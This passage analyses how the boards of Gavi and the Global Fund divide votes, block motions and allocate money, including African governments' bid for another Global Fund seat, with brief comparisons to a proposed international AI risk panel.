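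Gavi expects the unaffiliated members to judge impartially and to bring skills that its partners may lack. The Governance Committee looks for experience in fields such as auditing, investment, private fundraising, commercial law, marketing and health care. Someone who had run a vaccination programme in a poor country could qualify under health care, but no rule reserves a place for such a person.

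Unaffiliated members can also hold important posts. Minutes from Gavi (2020) show that they chaired the Audit and Finance Committee and the Investment Committee. One of them, David Sidwell, sat on three committees.

Whether the nine extra voters protect the weaker states depends on how they vote. Without them the board would have 18 voters, seven of whom could block a motion, so the five implementing governments would need two allies. With them, the governments need five allies, but any of the nine might be persuaded to join them. If three do, the governments again need two allies from the other representatives. The governments are better off than on the smaller board if four or more of the nine side with them, and worse off if two or fewer do.

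Passing a proposal is harder. Without the nine unaffiliated members, the board would have 18 votes, and the implementing governments would need seven allies to reach the required 12. On the actual board they need 13 allies, so the unaffiliated members leave them worse off unless at least six of the nine support them.

There is little evidence on what unaffiliated members do. Lambin, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Legitimacy in 21st-Century Polylateralism*, quote a policy expert who thought these members had strengthened Gavi's governance because they questioned governments, civil society and industry equally. The expert said they "didn't have any skin in the game" over who should get more money or be in charge. Some other interviewees also thought independent experts could balance the politics of the board.

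This is praise for fairness, and a fair-minded member may well vote against a health minister whose case is weak. It doesn't suggest that a third of the unaffiliated members reliably side with the implementing governments. The unaffiliated members look more like a check on every constituency than a protection for the poorest ones. That check is limited, because at full attendance the nine of them are one vote short of blocking a motion, so the 18 representatives could pass one that all nine opposed.

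Seats for unaffiliated experts would also dilute the votes of non-developing states on an AI panel. Experts who know how to test frontier models may have worked for the companies that build them, or hope to work there. Non-developing states would need some say in choosing the experts, who might otherwise not vote with them.

### Manufacturers on the board

Vaccine manufacturers have sat on Gavi's board since its first formal meeting in October 1999. Gavi buys their products, so they have a direct interest in many of its decisions. Industry executives fill the seats. Under the 2014 procedures of a network of manufacturers from developing countries, its executive committee chooses the chief executive or a senior vice-president of a member company for a three-year term (DCVMN, 2014).

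The developing-country manufacturers are not natural allies of the implementing governments, even if they come from the same regions, because they sell vaccines that the governments want to be cheap. In 2013, for example, an Indian company agreed to supply a five-in-one childhood vaccine for $1.19 a dose, when the average price a year earlier had been $2.17. Large sums depend on agreements like this one and on which vaccines the board decides to fund.

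Conflicts of interest were fairly rare while a separate board controlled the money, but they became more important after the merger. In 2011 the manufacturers' delegations had to leave the room before the board discussed and decided whether to fund vaccines against diseases it did not yet cover.

Klabbers recounts that the manufacturers thought this was too harsh. They could have told the board useful things, such as how long it takes to start producing a vaccine. They also pointed out that other members had an interest too, since donors might have to pay for the new vaccines and implementing countries might receive them.

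The following year the manufacturers gave up their seat on the Executive Committee, a smaller body that took some decisions for the board. Its chair, Dagfinn Høybråten, said the move would simplify discussions and decisions, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012). Gavi abolished the Executive Committee in 2017.

When the board held similar discussions in later years, the manufacturers could stay, make a statement and answer questions, but they could not vote. Gavi eventually extended this rule to any organisation or constituency that might receive funding as a result of a decision. These members can now join the discussion but must not vote, and the minutes record that they did not.

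Recusal can lower the number of members needed to block a motion, because those who do not vote are not counted. If both manufacturers recuse themselves, the number falls from ten to nine. If the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Bank must also do so, because Gavi pays them for work in countries, it falls to eight, and the five implementing governments would need only three allies.

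However, the same rule could take away the implementing governments' own votes. Their countries receive Gavi's money and vaccines, so a literal reading of the rule would let them discuss whether those countries should get more but bar them from voting on it. Donors could still vote on the same question, although the decision affects their budgets too. Klabbers does not describe how the board treats implementing governments when it sets a general funding policy. The board may well apply the rule only to narrower cases, since it would make little sense to give these governments five seats and then exclude them from most decisions about money.

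International agencies raised a related objection in 2009. Gian Luca Burci, then the World Health Organization's legal counsel, wrote that they were reluctant to regard pursuing their mandates as a corporate interest they had to disclose. Many seem to have thought that only a body that stood to profit could have a conflict of interest.

The manufacturers' complaint would be stronger for an AI panel, since developers hold most of the test results the panel would need. Under Gavi's later rule, a developer could explain its results and answer questions but not vote on its own threshold. The panel would still have to decide whether the state that hosts the developer and taxes its profits also has a conflict of interest.

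Gavi leaves some decisions to a much smaller group than its full board. In 2020, the Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee, which the board's chair leads, was the only one of five standing committees that could decide for the board, while the others could only advise. The committee presumably exists to keep information about prices and contracts among a few people, since a manufacturer could use that information in negotiations. In June 2020, the Governance Committee discussed letting the Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee, perhaps with different members, approve transactions for COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for many countries.

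A committee like this protects sensitive information, but it also removes some decisions from members who do not sit on it. The Statutes limit this by barring the board from delegating its power to change the list of eligible countries, approve the long-term strategy or start a major new funding programme. Gavi (2017) also reported that Governance Committee members had little or no appetite for giving decision rights to the board's committees. Implementing governments therefore keep their votes on the largest questions, though the advisory committees still shape the proposals before the full board sees them. The same report described strengthening developing countries' role in governance, particularly in committees, as "work in progress".

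### Losing a vote without having to obey

Under another rule in Article 15 that matters for weaker states, no board decision binds any organisation that supplies a member. Board members also don't have to take decisions that conflict with their own organisation's constitution, rules or policies. For example, the World Health Organization can lose a vote on Gavi's board and keep its own vaccine policy, and a donor government can lose one without owing Gavi any money.

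The clause also protects implementing governments. A country has to ask for a vaccine before Gavi will pay for it, so the board cannot make a health ministry introduce one. But the clause protects these governments less than it protects donors, because a donor that ignores a decision keeps its money, while a government that rejects Gavi's conditions may go without the vaccines.

Gavi can work this way because its board mainly decides how to spend money that Gavi already has or expects to receive. Most of its decisions take effect even if an outvoted member does nothing. An AI risk threshold, by contrast, has an effect only if developers change what they do. If a panel copied this clause, the United States could lose a vote on a threshold and still leave its companies free to ignore it.

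### Ministers who spoke for their own countries

Lambin and colleagues offer the most direct recent evidence on whether the people in the implementing seats use them well. They compared Gavi, the Global Fund and the Global Financing Facility, a World Bank-hosted fund for the health of women, children and adolescents. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 15 people, mostly between June 2022 and February 2023. Eight were current or former senior officials of the funds, and seven were academic or policy experts.

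The funds were judged against two international agreements on aid, the Paris Declaration of 2005 and the Busan Partnership of 2011. Both agreements call for recipient countries to set their own priorities, for donors and recipients to be accountable, and for everyone with a stake to take part. All three did reasonably well on expertise and attention to results. None met the standard for democratic legitimacy, largely because their boards gave so much influence to financiers and partners from richer countries.

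Lambin and colleagues rated Gavi the best of the three on board decisions. They liked that its members take part as equals and decide by consensus, and they criticised the Global Fund's two groups for giving donors a veto. This ranking is open to question because the two groups also give implementers a veto, while at Gavi the board votes if consensus fails, and implementing governments can easily lose that vote. Gavi's arrangement is better for implementing governments only if the other members would rather keep talking than outvote them.

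The study also gets some figures wrong. It puts recipient countries at a quarter of Gavi's board, but they hold five of 27 votes, which is less than a fifth. It also gives them five voting seats at the Global Fund, where they have seven. The main criticism still holds for Gavi, since the correct share there is even smaller.

Each implementing country seems to have a slightly larger share of the votes at Gavi than a sub-Saharan country has at the Global Fund, but implementing countries still have no veto. In 2024, 54 countries could apply to Gavi for new vaccine support. If only those countries shared the five seats, each would have about 0.34 per cent of the votes, compared with 0.21 to 0.23 per cent at the Global Fund.

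One Gavi interviewee described a problem that no voting rule can fix. Health ministers on the board were supposed to represent whole regions, but "they often only talked about their own country". The interviewee thought real representation needed supporting work, which in turn needed funding. A minister running a department may not have the staff to consult ten or more other governments, especially when the papers can arrive only ten business days before a meeting. Rivers had noticed a similar lack of support staff among government members at the Global Fund.

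This is one person's recollection, from the fund's side. The study had no separate group of interviewees from implementing governments, who might have blamed the timetable or the length of the papers instead. If the account is right, the five seats are even weaker. A minister who has not consulted the rest of the cluster cannot promise potential allies that its governments will support a position, and those governments may learn of a decision only after their representative has agreed to it.

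Gavi has responded by supporting government members, so that countries with few resources can represent their constituencies better. Lambin and colleagues mention this support in a single sentence and give no evidence of whether it has worked. A useful test would be whether ministers now consult their clusters before meetings and ever argue for something their own country does not need.

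## How the Global Fund board has divided its money

The implementer group's veto has had little visible effect on how the Global Fund divides its money. Most of the well-documented disputes were about whether to spend more or to spend sooner. When the board fails to agree in such a dispute, it spends nothing, so a veto does not help the countries that want the money. These countries' best-documented success came in 2004, when several donors refused to support an American attempt to delay new grants.

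### Rounds 4 and 5

In its early years, the Fund gave out money in rounds. The board invited proposals, an independent Technical Review Panel assessed them, and the board approved the good ones. A round could not begin until the board decided to launch it, so members could delay it by blocking that decision.

American and British officials wanted to postpone Round 4 until the Fund had raised more money, according to The Advocate (2003), an American magazine. The Fund had just awarded about $623 million to programmes in 50 countries, and had borrowed $101 million of that against future donations. The board kept the round on schedule.

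In VOA's *Global Fund To Fight AIDS Announces Grants, But Funds Remains Short* (2003), Asia Russell of the campaign group Health GAP said that the board members most affected by the epidemics had overcome the donors' objections. Russell was a fierce critic of the donors, and her claim is hard to check without a vote count. The victory was also limited, because the board guaranteed only one funding round for the following year when many had hoped for two.

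The dispute over Round 5 is better documented. Rivers's *Future Grants* describes the positions before the board met in Arusha, Tanzania, in November 2004. NGOs, developing-country governments and the Fund's staff wanted to launch the round at once and approve grants in July 2005. The United States, apparently with support from Japan and France, wanted to delay both steps by six to twelve months. It argued that too many existing grants were moving slowly, that the staff could not cope and that there was not enough money. American embassies reportedly asked board members in their home countries to support a delay (The Advocate, 2004).

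Renewing existing grants in 2005 would cost $1.31 billion, $285 million more than donors had so far promised for that year. Other members replied that donors would pledge hundreds of millions more before the end of the year, and that the Fund could relax its rule requiring the full cost of a grant to be in the bank before anyone signs the agreement. Aidspan's *Weak Donor Support May Result in a Shrinking Global Fund* described the underlying disagreement as whether countries' needs or donors' generosity should determine how much the Fund spends.

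After a debate that lasted three hours, according to VOA, the board voted unanimously to invite proposals in March 2005 and approve grants at the end of September. Counted from July 2005, the American plan would have put approvals between January and July 2006. The implementers accepted a delay of about two months, while the United States agreed to approvals at least three months earlier than under its plan.

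The United States may have given way because it lacked the votes to block the launch. If the two-thirds rule already applied, blocking it took four donor-group votes, and the United States, Japan and France had three. Canada and some other donors had indicated before the meeting that they did not support the American position. The developing-country governments also made a compromise easier. They had sometimes declined to side with the NGOs, but this time they insisted on an immediate launch while saying that they cared less about the exact month of approval. Their own veto could not help them, because the United States did not need a motion to delay the round.

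Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary and board chair, praised the consensus in the Global Fund's (2004) announcement as a sign of both commitment and "fiscal prudence". The Advocate (2004) reported the same vote as a five-month delay to new grants. The vote set dates but no amount. Rivers calculated that if donors gave as much in 2005 as in 2004, Round 5 would have about $400 million, whereas the proposals approved in Round 4 had cost $1 billion.

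The board did force a rewrite of one proposal in June 2004, but it concerned the conditions for grants, not their size. The proposal set requirements for country coordinating mechanisms, the national committees that prepare applications and oversee grants. After an animated debate, the board turned every requirement into a recommendation, according to Rivers's *Key Decisions Made by Global Fund Board*. Governments gained more freedom in running these committees, and NGOs may have lost a guaranteed place on them. It is unclear who pressed for the change, and the implementer group may not have been united on it.

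### The cancellation of Round 11

The board approved the launch of Round 11 in December 2010 and left its plans unchanged in May 2011. The Fund invited proposals that August, and many national committees put enormous work into them, according to i-Base's *Analysis of why the Global Fund cancelled Round 11* (2011), which republished an Aidspan article. The board cancelled the round at a meeting in Accra that November.

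Cancelling the round required passing a motion, so four implementers could presumably have blocked it. It is unclear how either group voted. According to KFF's *Global Fund Cancels Round 11 Grants, Approves New Strategy And Organization Plan*, the board had just seen a new forecast that showed less money available because of budget problems in donor countries and low interest rates. If the implementers had blocked the cancellation, their countries would have kept applying for money that the Fund did not expect to have.

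Only one donor, Denmark, had officially reduced its pledge, i-Base reported, and the cut of about $10 million was well under 1 per cent of what Round 11 would have needed. The American contribution depended on Congress approving the money each year, which the Fund could not count on. Some participants privately blamed the staff for launching the round without allowing for these risks, and others blamed the board for accepting the forecast it saw in May.

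No group of countries clearly gained when the board cancelled Round 11. Countries that had planned to apply lost the most. Those with existing grants faced tougher renewal rules, which the board hoped would save money for new proposals (Rivers, 2011, *Board Cancels Round 11 and Introduces Tough New Rules for Grant Renewals*).

### Two African votes against the strategy

The Fund later replaced rounds with three-year grant cycles, in which each eligible country receives an allocation. The disputes moved to the policies that determine the allocations. In July 2021 the two sub-Saharan constituencies voted against the framework for the Fund's 2023–2028 strategy but were outvoted.

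The African constituencies wanted a separate allocation for health systems, to pay for needs such as laboratories, data and supply chains. They also wanted the Global Fund's strategy framework to recognise governments' role in delivering services, as they explained in Aidspan's *Why the African Constituencies Voted No for the Global Fund Strategy Framework* (2021). They had been making these points for months, but submitted their amendments only the night before the meeting, after the deadline.

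The board therefore had to vote on whether to discuss the amendments. According to *Global Fund Extraordinary Board Meeting Approves Revised Strategy Framework* (Campbell White, 2021), some members thought that ignoring the deadline would set a dangerous precedent, while others pointed out that the board had taken amendments from the floor before. Too few members supported a discussion, so the board never considered the amendments. They also included a request to discuss how the Fund splits its money among the three diseases.

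The two African constituencies needed two more implementers to block the framework. NGOs and communities were unlikely to help, because they had spent months getting communities to the centre of the text and may have seen the emphasis on governments as a threat. The African constituencies said they did not want to push anyone out. They received an assurance that the longer strategy document would deal with their concerns.

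### From new policies to smaller allocations

In November 2024, in Lilongwe, Malawi, the board unanimously changed the four policies that most affect who gets the Fund's money. The new eligibility and allocation rules direct more money to low-income countries and a larger share to tuberculosis and malaria. The board also tightened the co-financing rules, which set how much countries must spend from their own budgets. Finally, it chose priorities for catalytic investments, which pay for work that country allocations do not fully cover, such as making new medicines easier to obtain.

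The Fund's release, republished by allAfrica, does not report any constituency's position. Low-income countries, including many in sub-Saharan Africa, gained from the changes. Latin America and Eastern Europe, where most countries are middle-income, probably had the most to lose, but they had too few votes to block the changes alone. The board had also changed how it split money between diseases. The African constituencies had tried to discuss that split in 2021, but this does not show that they caused the change.

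The Fund made its first large cuts without a board vote, so implementers had no chance to veto them. In 2025 donors' contributions became so uncertain that the Fund took $1.4 billion out of country budgets in the middle of a grant cycle. The board discussed this "reprioritisation" in May, but its only formal decisions at that meeting were about the agenda, the rapporteur and the Technical Review Panel.

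Members did ask for changes. The Global Fund's *Report of the 53rd Board Meeting* (2025) seldom names who spoke, but several requests reflected the concerns of implementing countries:

| Request or concern | Response from the Fund's staff |
|---|---|
| Do not penalise countries whose grants started late or that had planned malaria campaigns for the final year, and so had more unspent money | New budgets would take account of unspent money expected to remain during the grant |
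| Say whether countries' co-financing commitments would change | They would not fall |
| Leave enough time to consult national committees, including civil society | Staff would help weaker committees, but still aimed to finish by the end of September |
| Keep an independent review of large changes | The review panel would advise on the overall approach, and countries could ask it to review their own changes |

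The reply on co-financing clearly went against implementing countries, which would receive less but still owe what they had promised. The Fund's inspectors later visited five countries and found strong engagement and some frustration with the timetable.

By February 2026 donors had pledged $12.64 billion for the eighth replenishment, against a target of $18 billion. The board then approved allocations of $10.78 billion to countries. The decision in the Global Fund's *Report of the 54th Board Meeting* (2026) shows how the first figure became the second:

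| Item | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Pledges | 12.643 |
| Pledges after adjustments | 12.055 |
| Unspent money from the previous cycle | + 0.200 |
| Operating costs | − 0.930 |
| Contributions restricted to particular uses | − 0.544 |
| Available to allocate (rounded) | 10.780 |
| Catalytic investments | − 0.260 |
| Deliberate over-allocation | + 0.263 |
| Allocations to countries | 10.783 |

The over-allocation means the Fund promised countries $263 million more than it expected to have, on the assumption that some of them would not spend everything. If extra money becomes available later, the Fund will first use it to cover this gap.

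Country allocations were 9.3 per cent lower than after the 2025 cuts. Including the $1.4 billion cut in 2025, they were probably just under a fifth lower than at the start of the previous cycle. Over the same period, earmarked and catalytic funding rose by 29.7 per cent. Private donors had set aside $306 million for catalytic work, on top of the board's $260 million. Some members asked whether catalytic money would do more good in country allocations, but the board kept its $260 million for catalytic work. It had less control over the private money because the donors had already chosen its purpose.

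Implementing constituencies made several requests in their written statements. The two African constituencies asked the Fund to rely more on countries' own systems and donors to pay their pledges on time. South East Asia wanted protection for countries with many cases and for those close to eliminating a disease. The Eastern Mediterranean wanted allocations to keep reflecting countries' vulnerability.

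They got some of this, though no board decision could make donors pay on time. The staff had tried to limit cuts for the poorest and most fragile countries, and had moved about 1 per cent of the funding to the worst gaps in malaria programmes. The African constituencies, which put their share of the world's malaria cases at 95 per cent, probably gained from this move. The staff could have moved up to 2 per cent, but HIV and tuberculosis programmes were short of money too.

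The Fund also plans to stop paying for many programmes. According to UA.News' *Dr. Mark Dybul to lead the Global Fund from 2027*, which relays a report by Health Policy Watch, 61 programme components in 35 countries should move to domestic funding under the 2027–2029 grant cycle. A component is the Fund's support for one disease in one country. In February the Executive Director spoke of up to 80 components over two cycles, and the 61 are probably the first of these.

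The Developing Country NGO delegation wanted the timing to depend on whether a country was ready, not mainly on its income. The African constituencies wanted countries to define their own paths to self-reliance. Other members worried about the pace in some regions. The staff said the timelines took account of health systems and ability to pay as well as income. Countries in the first group would have at least four years to plan, with their last grants ending by 2030. The staff also promised more guidance and a way to measure success. Countries can therefore help plan the Fund's exit, but the Fund tells them when they will get their last allocation.

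According to the February release on allAfrica, the board "agreed" to allocate money in line with these changes. But the meeting report lists the paper on the changes as "for input", and the board took no separate vote on it. Implementers could have proposed a motion to slow the transitions, but they would have needed the donor group's support to pass it.

The African constituencies had more success in July 2026, when the board approved a mechanism that lets countries buy health products through the Fund with their own money. The African Constituency Bureau (2026), which supports the two constituencies, welcomed the mechanism because it is voluntary and open to regional buying groups. The mechanism keeps this money separate from grants, so donors did not have to give up any of the allocations they had already agreed. The replenishment had by then risen slightly to $12.68 billion, the Developing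 Country NGO Delegation reported.

### What unanimity can hide

A unanimous vote may mean that everyone agreed, that members had settled their differences beforehand, or that nobody had a workable alternative. The vote count is the same in all three cases, but implementers necessarily win a concession only when members have settled their differences beforehand.

If members agreed from the start, their written positions from before the talks should match the decision. If they bargained, the final text should differ from the first draft, and the changes should follow objections from particular members. The Round 5 vote was a bargain of this kind. Rivers recorded what each side wanted beforehand, and both had to compromise. For the November 2024 changes, the useful evidence would be the early committee drafts and the statements of the Latin American and East European constituencies. If those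 constituencies objected and the drafts then changed, they probably won something. If the drafts stayed the same despite their objections, they may have voted yes because they knew they would lose.

A lack of alternatives is harder to detect, because members may support a proposal they dislike. Considering what would have happened if the vote had failed helps to reveal it. In February 2026 implementers could have blocked the allocations, but that would have held up money for their own countries without raising any new pledges. The Developing Country NGO delegation said in its statement that the funding was insufficient and warned that communities would bear most of the cuts. The allocations still passed unanimously, which looks more like a lack of alternatives than agreement.

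The United States gave the clearest example of a yes vote that hid an objection. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against the updated catalytic priorities, which passed 19 to one. It then joined the unanimous vote for the overall budget, which included $260 million for those priorities. It had also voted for the original priorities in November 2024, before its government changed. Someone who saw only the unanimous votes would think the United States had supported the catalytic investments throughout.

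An AI panel that tries for consensus before voting would have the same problem. It could publish the first draft of each threshold and every constituency's written position before talks begin, so that outsiders could see which constituencies had changed their positions. The Global Fund attaches constituency statements to its meeting reports, but the minutes often attribute points to "some" members, which makes it hard to tell how an objection affected the result.

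The implementers' veto may also affect proposals before anyone drafts a motion. Staff who expect four implementers to block an idea have little reason to put it to the board, and the record of decisions would not show that they had dropped it. Abandoned drafts and interviews with staff could reveal such cases. A comparison with Gavi, where implementing governments have no veto, would also help. If the Global Fund's staff regularly soften proposals such as higher co-financing before they reach the board, and Gavi's staff do not, the veto probably has more influence than the voting record shows.

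## The African governments' request for another Global Fund seat

The governments of sub-Saharan Africa share two of the 20 votes on the Global Fund's board. They have twice sought a bigger share, in 2014 and in 2023–24, and neither attempt reached a vote.

### Two attempts in ten years

The 2014 discussion was short. Other members asked the African constituencies to explain their position better and provide evidence for it, according to *It is time to increase Africa’s governmental representation on the governing board*, a 2025 commentary by Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues in BMJ Global Health. The next discussion ran from October 2023 to July 2024, outside formal board meetings, and nobody put forward a proposal. Board members had mixed or lukewarm views. Donors and civil society in particular wanted a better explanation of why Africa needed the seat.

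Members had some reason to ask for a better case. In November 2023, Essie wrote in *How to improve Global Fund governance* that the African constituencies wanted two more seats. The African Constituency Bureau, which supports them, published almost the same article but requested "at least one". The difference matters because African governments could gain a veto of their own with two extra seats but not with one. Essie's breakdown of the countries by income also covers only 40 of the 46 and wrongly lists South Africa as a high-income country. These slips don't damage the main argument, but they would not have impressed members who already wanted a better case.

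Many members were also reluctant to change the board close to a replenishment. The talks began in October 2023, only 13 months after the September 2022 pledging conference. Some caution made more sense by the time they ended in July 2024, because the Fund starts asking donors for money long before a round closes, and the next one closed in February 2026. But if 13 months after a conference is already too late, a three-year cycle leaves African governments very little time to ask for anything that donors might dislike.

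In September 2025, Nalugala and colleagues again argued for at least one more seat. Their commentary is a detailed public account of the campaign, but it is also advocacy, and it summarises the opponents' reasons without naming or quoting any opponent.

### The case from need

The commentary starts from a principle of democratic theory, that people should be able to influence policies that greatly affect their lives. One way to apply it is to share out seats according to how badly a policy's subject affects each group, or how much each group needs. On most such measures the two African constituencies have far too few. They hold 10 per cent of the board's votes, while their countries accounted for 71 per cent of the Fund's allocations in 2023. (Nalugala and colleagues count 47 countries. Essie counts 46, and so did the African Constituency in July 2026.)

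Comparing 71 per cent with 10 per cent exaggerates the gap, because half of the board's votes belong to the donor group, whose members mostly have seats because they give money. A fairer comparison looks only at the seven seats for developing-country governments. The table shows how many of those seven sub-Saharan Africa would get if the board shared them out in proportion to each of Nalugala and colleagues' figures.

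| Measure | Share of the two African constituencies | Proportional number of the seven seats |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund allocations | 71% | 5.0 |
| Malaria deaths | 95% | 6.7 |
| HIV deaths | 60% | 4.2 |
| Tuberculosis deaths | 33% | 2.3 |

The principle supports more African seats on three of the four measures, but it does not settle how many. Africa would have nearly all of the seats if they were distributed by malaria deaths, but roughly the two it has now if they were distributed by tuberculosis deaths. Distributing them by allocations would give Africa five and leave two for Asia, Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa together. The African constituencies have not asked for close to that many, so their request looks more like a political compromise than the result of a calculation.

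Allocations are also an awkward basis for assigning votes, because the board decides the rules for them. A region that won a larger allocation would gain votes that it could use to win an even larger one. Counting deaths avoids this problem, although the board would have to decide how to weigh the three diseases against each other.

Essie argues that, whatever the proportions, one person cannot speak well for countries as different as South Africa and South Sudan, which share the seat for Eastern and Southern Africa. When the board discusses how the Fund should use its buying power, South Africa wants to make more medicines and vaccines at home. South Sudan, which has no such industry, needs the Fund to trust its health ministry or another local body with a grant, since only UN agencies had managed the Fund's grants there up to 2023.

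This seems a better reason for more seats than the share of allocations. But a third seat would reduce the average constituency only from 23 countries to about 15, and South Africa and South Sudan could easily end up together again. Separating them reliably would require grouping countries by circumstances instead of geography. Nalugala and colleagues note that the two regions contain 75 per cent of the places the Fund classes as "challenging operating environments", such as countries in conflict. Those countries might have more in common with each other than with their neighbours.

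Some critics told the African constituencies that they already had other voices on the board. African NGOs and communities can speak through the civil-society seats, and the Eastern Mediterranean seat, which a Tunisian held in November 2026, covers North Africa as well as the Middle East. Essie replies that an NGO cannot represent a government, which makes laws and is responsible for the whole population. Essie also replies that North Africa's epidemics are quite unlike those further south. Both replies are sound, but they show only that the other seats are poor substitutes for a government seat, not that two government seats are too few.

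Seats on an AI panel would be harder to allocate by need. The Global Fund can count deaths and grants in each country, though these measures give different results. Nobody has comparable data on how badly frontier AI might affect each non-developing state, and any measure, such as population or dependence on online banking, would favour some of these states over others.

### Would another seat improve results?

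Nalugala and colleagues also claim that another African seat would make the Fund's programmes work better. They argue that programmes led by a country's own government tend to fit local needs, last longer and attract more of the government's own money, and that more seats on the board would give African governments more ownership of the programmes.

They cite a good deal of research for the first step, including reviews of payment by results, of accountability in African health services and of South Africa's HIV programme, but nothing that measures what happens when a group of countries gains a board seat. The number of seats a government has in Geneva need not match how much control it has over clinics at home.

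By the commentary's figures, only 57 per cent of the Fund's money for 2023–2025 goes through African public financial systems. A third African board member could press for rules that raise that share. But such rules would still need seven donor-group votes, and donors who worry about fraud would have the same reasons to refuse as they do now.

The publicity made the claim more strongly than the commentary did. The commentary's summary says that the evidence "suggests" a seat would give greater opportunities for better programmes. In the University of Leeds' *Stronger African voice needed on global health bodies, research finds*, Garrett Wallace Brown, who led the research, says it "shows" that more representation "will lead to" them. Supporting Health Initiatives, a group at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, commissioned and paid for the work, and its co-executive director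 co-wrote the commentary. She told the university that the group wanted a complete change in how global health institutions are built. The commentary declares no competing interests. The claim may still be true, but these ties are a reason to want evidence from someone with less at stake.

A researcher could look for such evidence by comparing the policies the board adopted before and after the communities seat gained its vote, or by comparing regions whose constituencies have few members with regions whose constituencies have many. If small constituencies won more changes to draft policies, that would support the African case much better than research on national ownership does.

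### What a third seat would do to blocking

To add an African seat, the board would have to take one from another member of the implementer group or enlarge the group. Blocking a motion currently takes four of the ten implementers, so the two African members need two allies. The table shows how this would change, assuming that everyone attends and the two-thirds rule stays the same.

| Change | Votes in implementer group | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | African seats | Allies Africa needs to block |
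|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One seat moved to Africa | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One seat added | 11 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Two seats moved to Africa | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One seat moved and one added | 11 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Two seats added | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With one more seat, the African governments would therefore need one fewer ally to block a motion, whether the board added the seat or took it from another implementer. With two more, they could block a motion alone if at least one of the seats came from another implementer. If the board added both seats instead, blocking would take five votes, and the African governments would need as many allies as with one extra seat.

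A third African seat would not necessarily have changed the July 2021 vote on the strategy framework, which the two African members lost. If three African members had voted against the framework and every other implementer had voted for it, it would still have passed, with seven votes out of ten if the third seat had come from another region or eight out of 11 if the board had added a seat. In either case, a single abstention among the other implementers would have stopped it. The third seat would have given African governments a much stronger bargaining position, provided that at least one other member had doubts.

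Moving a seat would hurt whoever lost it. The Western Pacific and South East Asia might have to share a seat, for example, or the NGOs might go from two seats to one. The loser would need only three allies in the implementer group to stop the change, and it could probably find them among members who thought they might lose a seat next.

Adding a seat avoids this, but donors and civil society both told the African constituencies they were worried about the board's "balance". The worry seems misplaced for ordinary motions, because donors could still block one with four of their ten votes, whether there were ten or 11 implementers.

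The worry is more justified when the board chooses an Executive Director, since any 11 votes are enough at the final step. Eleven implementers could appoint the head of the Fund even if the whole donor group objected. The board could prevent this by raising the requirement to 12 votes.

It could also keep the numbers equal by adding a seat to each group, as members discussed in 2004. The extra donor seat could go to countries that share the non-voting seat for additional public donors. Some of them give more than some members of the voting constituencies, according to an interviewee in Morrow Sodali's *The Global Fund 2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment* (2024), a review that the Fund commissioned from the consultancy. With 11 votes in each group, four members of either could still block a motion, so existing members would keep their blocking power. The main drawback would be a larger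 board.

### Doing more with two seats

Opponents also said that the African constituencies should make better use of the seats they had before getting another. The 2021 vote gives this view some support, because the constituencies missed the deadline for their amendments.

The African Constituency Bureau exists to prevent that kind of failure. The NGO was set up in 2012 to give the two constituencies technical and governance support, and works from the headquarters of Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. It acts as the constituencies' secretariat, analyses policy and coordinates their positions. Morrow Sodali found that it also sets out how the constituencies rotate and nominate their board members, what skills those members should have and how the countries vote among themselves.

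Some opponents of the extra seat suggested strengthening the Bureau instead. Nalugala and colleagues reply, correctly, that the Fund could do both. The Bureau had been working for more than a decade when the second discussion began, yet other members still said that the constituencies used their seats badly. Either the Bureau had not done enough or no amount of preparation would satisfy those members. It is hard to tell which, because the commentary does not record anyone saying what good use of two seats would look like.

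Some evidence suggests that the African constituencies use their positions well. Each has a member on the Strategy Committee, which advises the board on strategy and oversees how the Fund carries it out. Together they hold two of its 12 votes, or 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent on the board. In *African representation in the Global Fund Strategy Committee* (Nyobe, 2026), Mele Djalo, who represented West and Central Africa on the committee for five years, says she was proud that grants became more flexible in countries with challenging operating environments, that African priorities such as health systems entered the Fund's strategy, and that the Fund reviewed the extra controls it applies in risky countries. This is her own account, and other constituencies may have wanted the same things. But it suggests that an experienced committee member can change a policy before the board sees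 it, which may be worth more than a third vote on the board.

### Prepared statements and divided duties

Morrow Sodali's assessment helps show which of Africa's difficulties another seat would solve. The consultants received 128 survey responses, held 49 interviews and observed the board's November 2023 meeting. Respondents scored statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

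Most of the people consulted thought that prepared statements were spoiling the meetings. Each constituency agrees on a text beforehand, and its member reads it out. The agenda usually allows one round of comments and a reply from the staff, and the board may then vote before the staff have answered all the members' questions. Some constituencies let their members improvise, but others do not, and a member who has negotiated a text with many governments can hardly change it on the spot. Much of the real discussion has moved to retreats and other informal meetings.

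A third seat would let African governments make a third statement, but it would help more if the smaller constituencies then trusted their board members to depart from the text of their statements. That might be easier in a constituency of 15 governments than in one of 23, though 15 is still a lot to satisfy.

Board members also have conflicting duties to their own country or employer, their constituency and the Fund as a whole. The statement that members put the Fund's interests ahead of their constituencies' got the lowest score in the survey, 0.07. Board members gave it 0.18, while the Fund's staff gave it −0.73. The South African deputy minister who holds the Eastern and Southern African seat may face an equally sharp conflict between the interests of his own country and those of the other 21. Splitting the constituency would leave him fewer countries to weigh against his own, but it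 would not remove the conflict.

Constituencies also struggle with a lack of time and staff. Donor constituencies typically have teams that read and summarise the board papers, and some of their members do board work as part of their normal job. Many implementer members do it on top of another job. The Fund pays some of the implementer constituencies' costs, including a coordinator's salary, travel and outside advice, but some constituencies said the money could fall short. One interviewee complained that 600 pages were unmanageable for a constituency of ten countries that needed translations. Each African constituency has more than twice that many countries. A third seat would leave each team with fewer governments to consult, but it would need its own team.

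In the survey, however, implementers were more positive than donors about whether members were comfortable challenging each other at meetings. Their score was 0.50, compared with 0.08 for donors. Both groups told the consultants that they could take part effectively in decisions. African members may have been less satisfied than other implementers, but the published scores do not show their answers separately.

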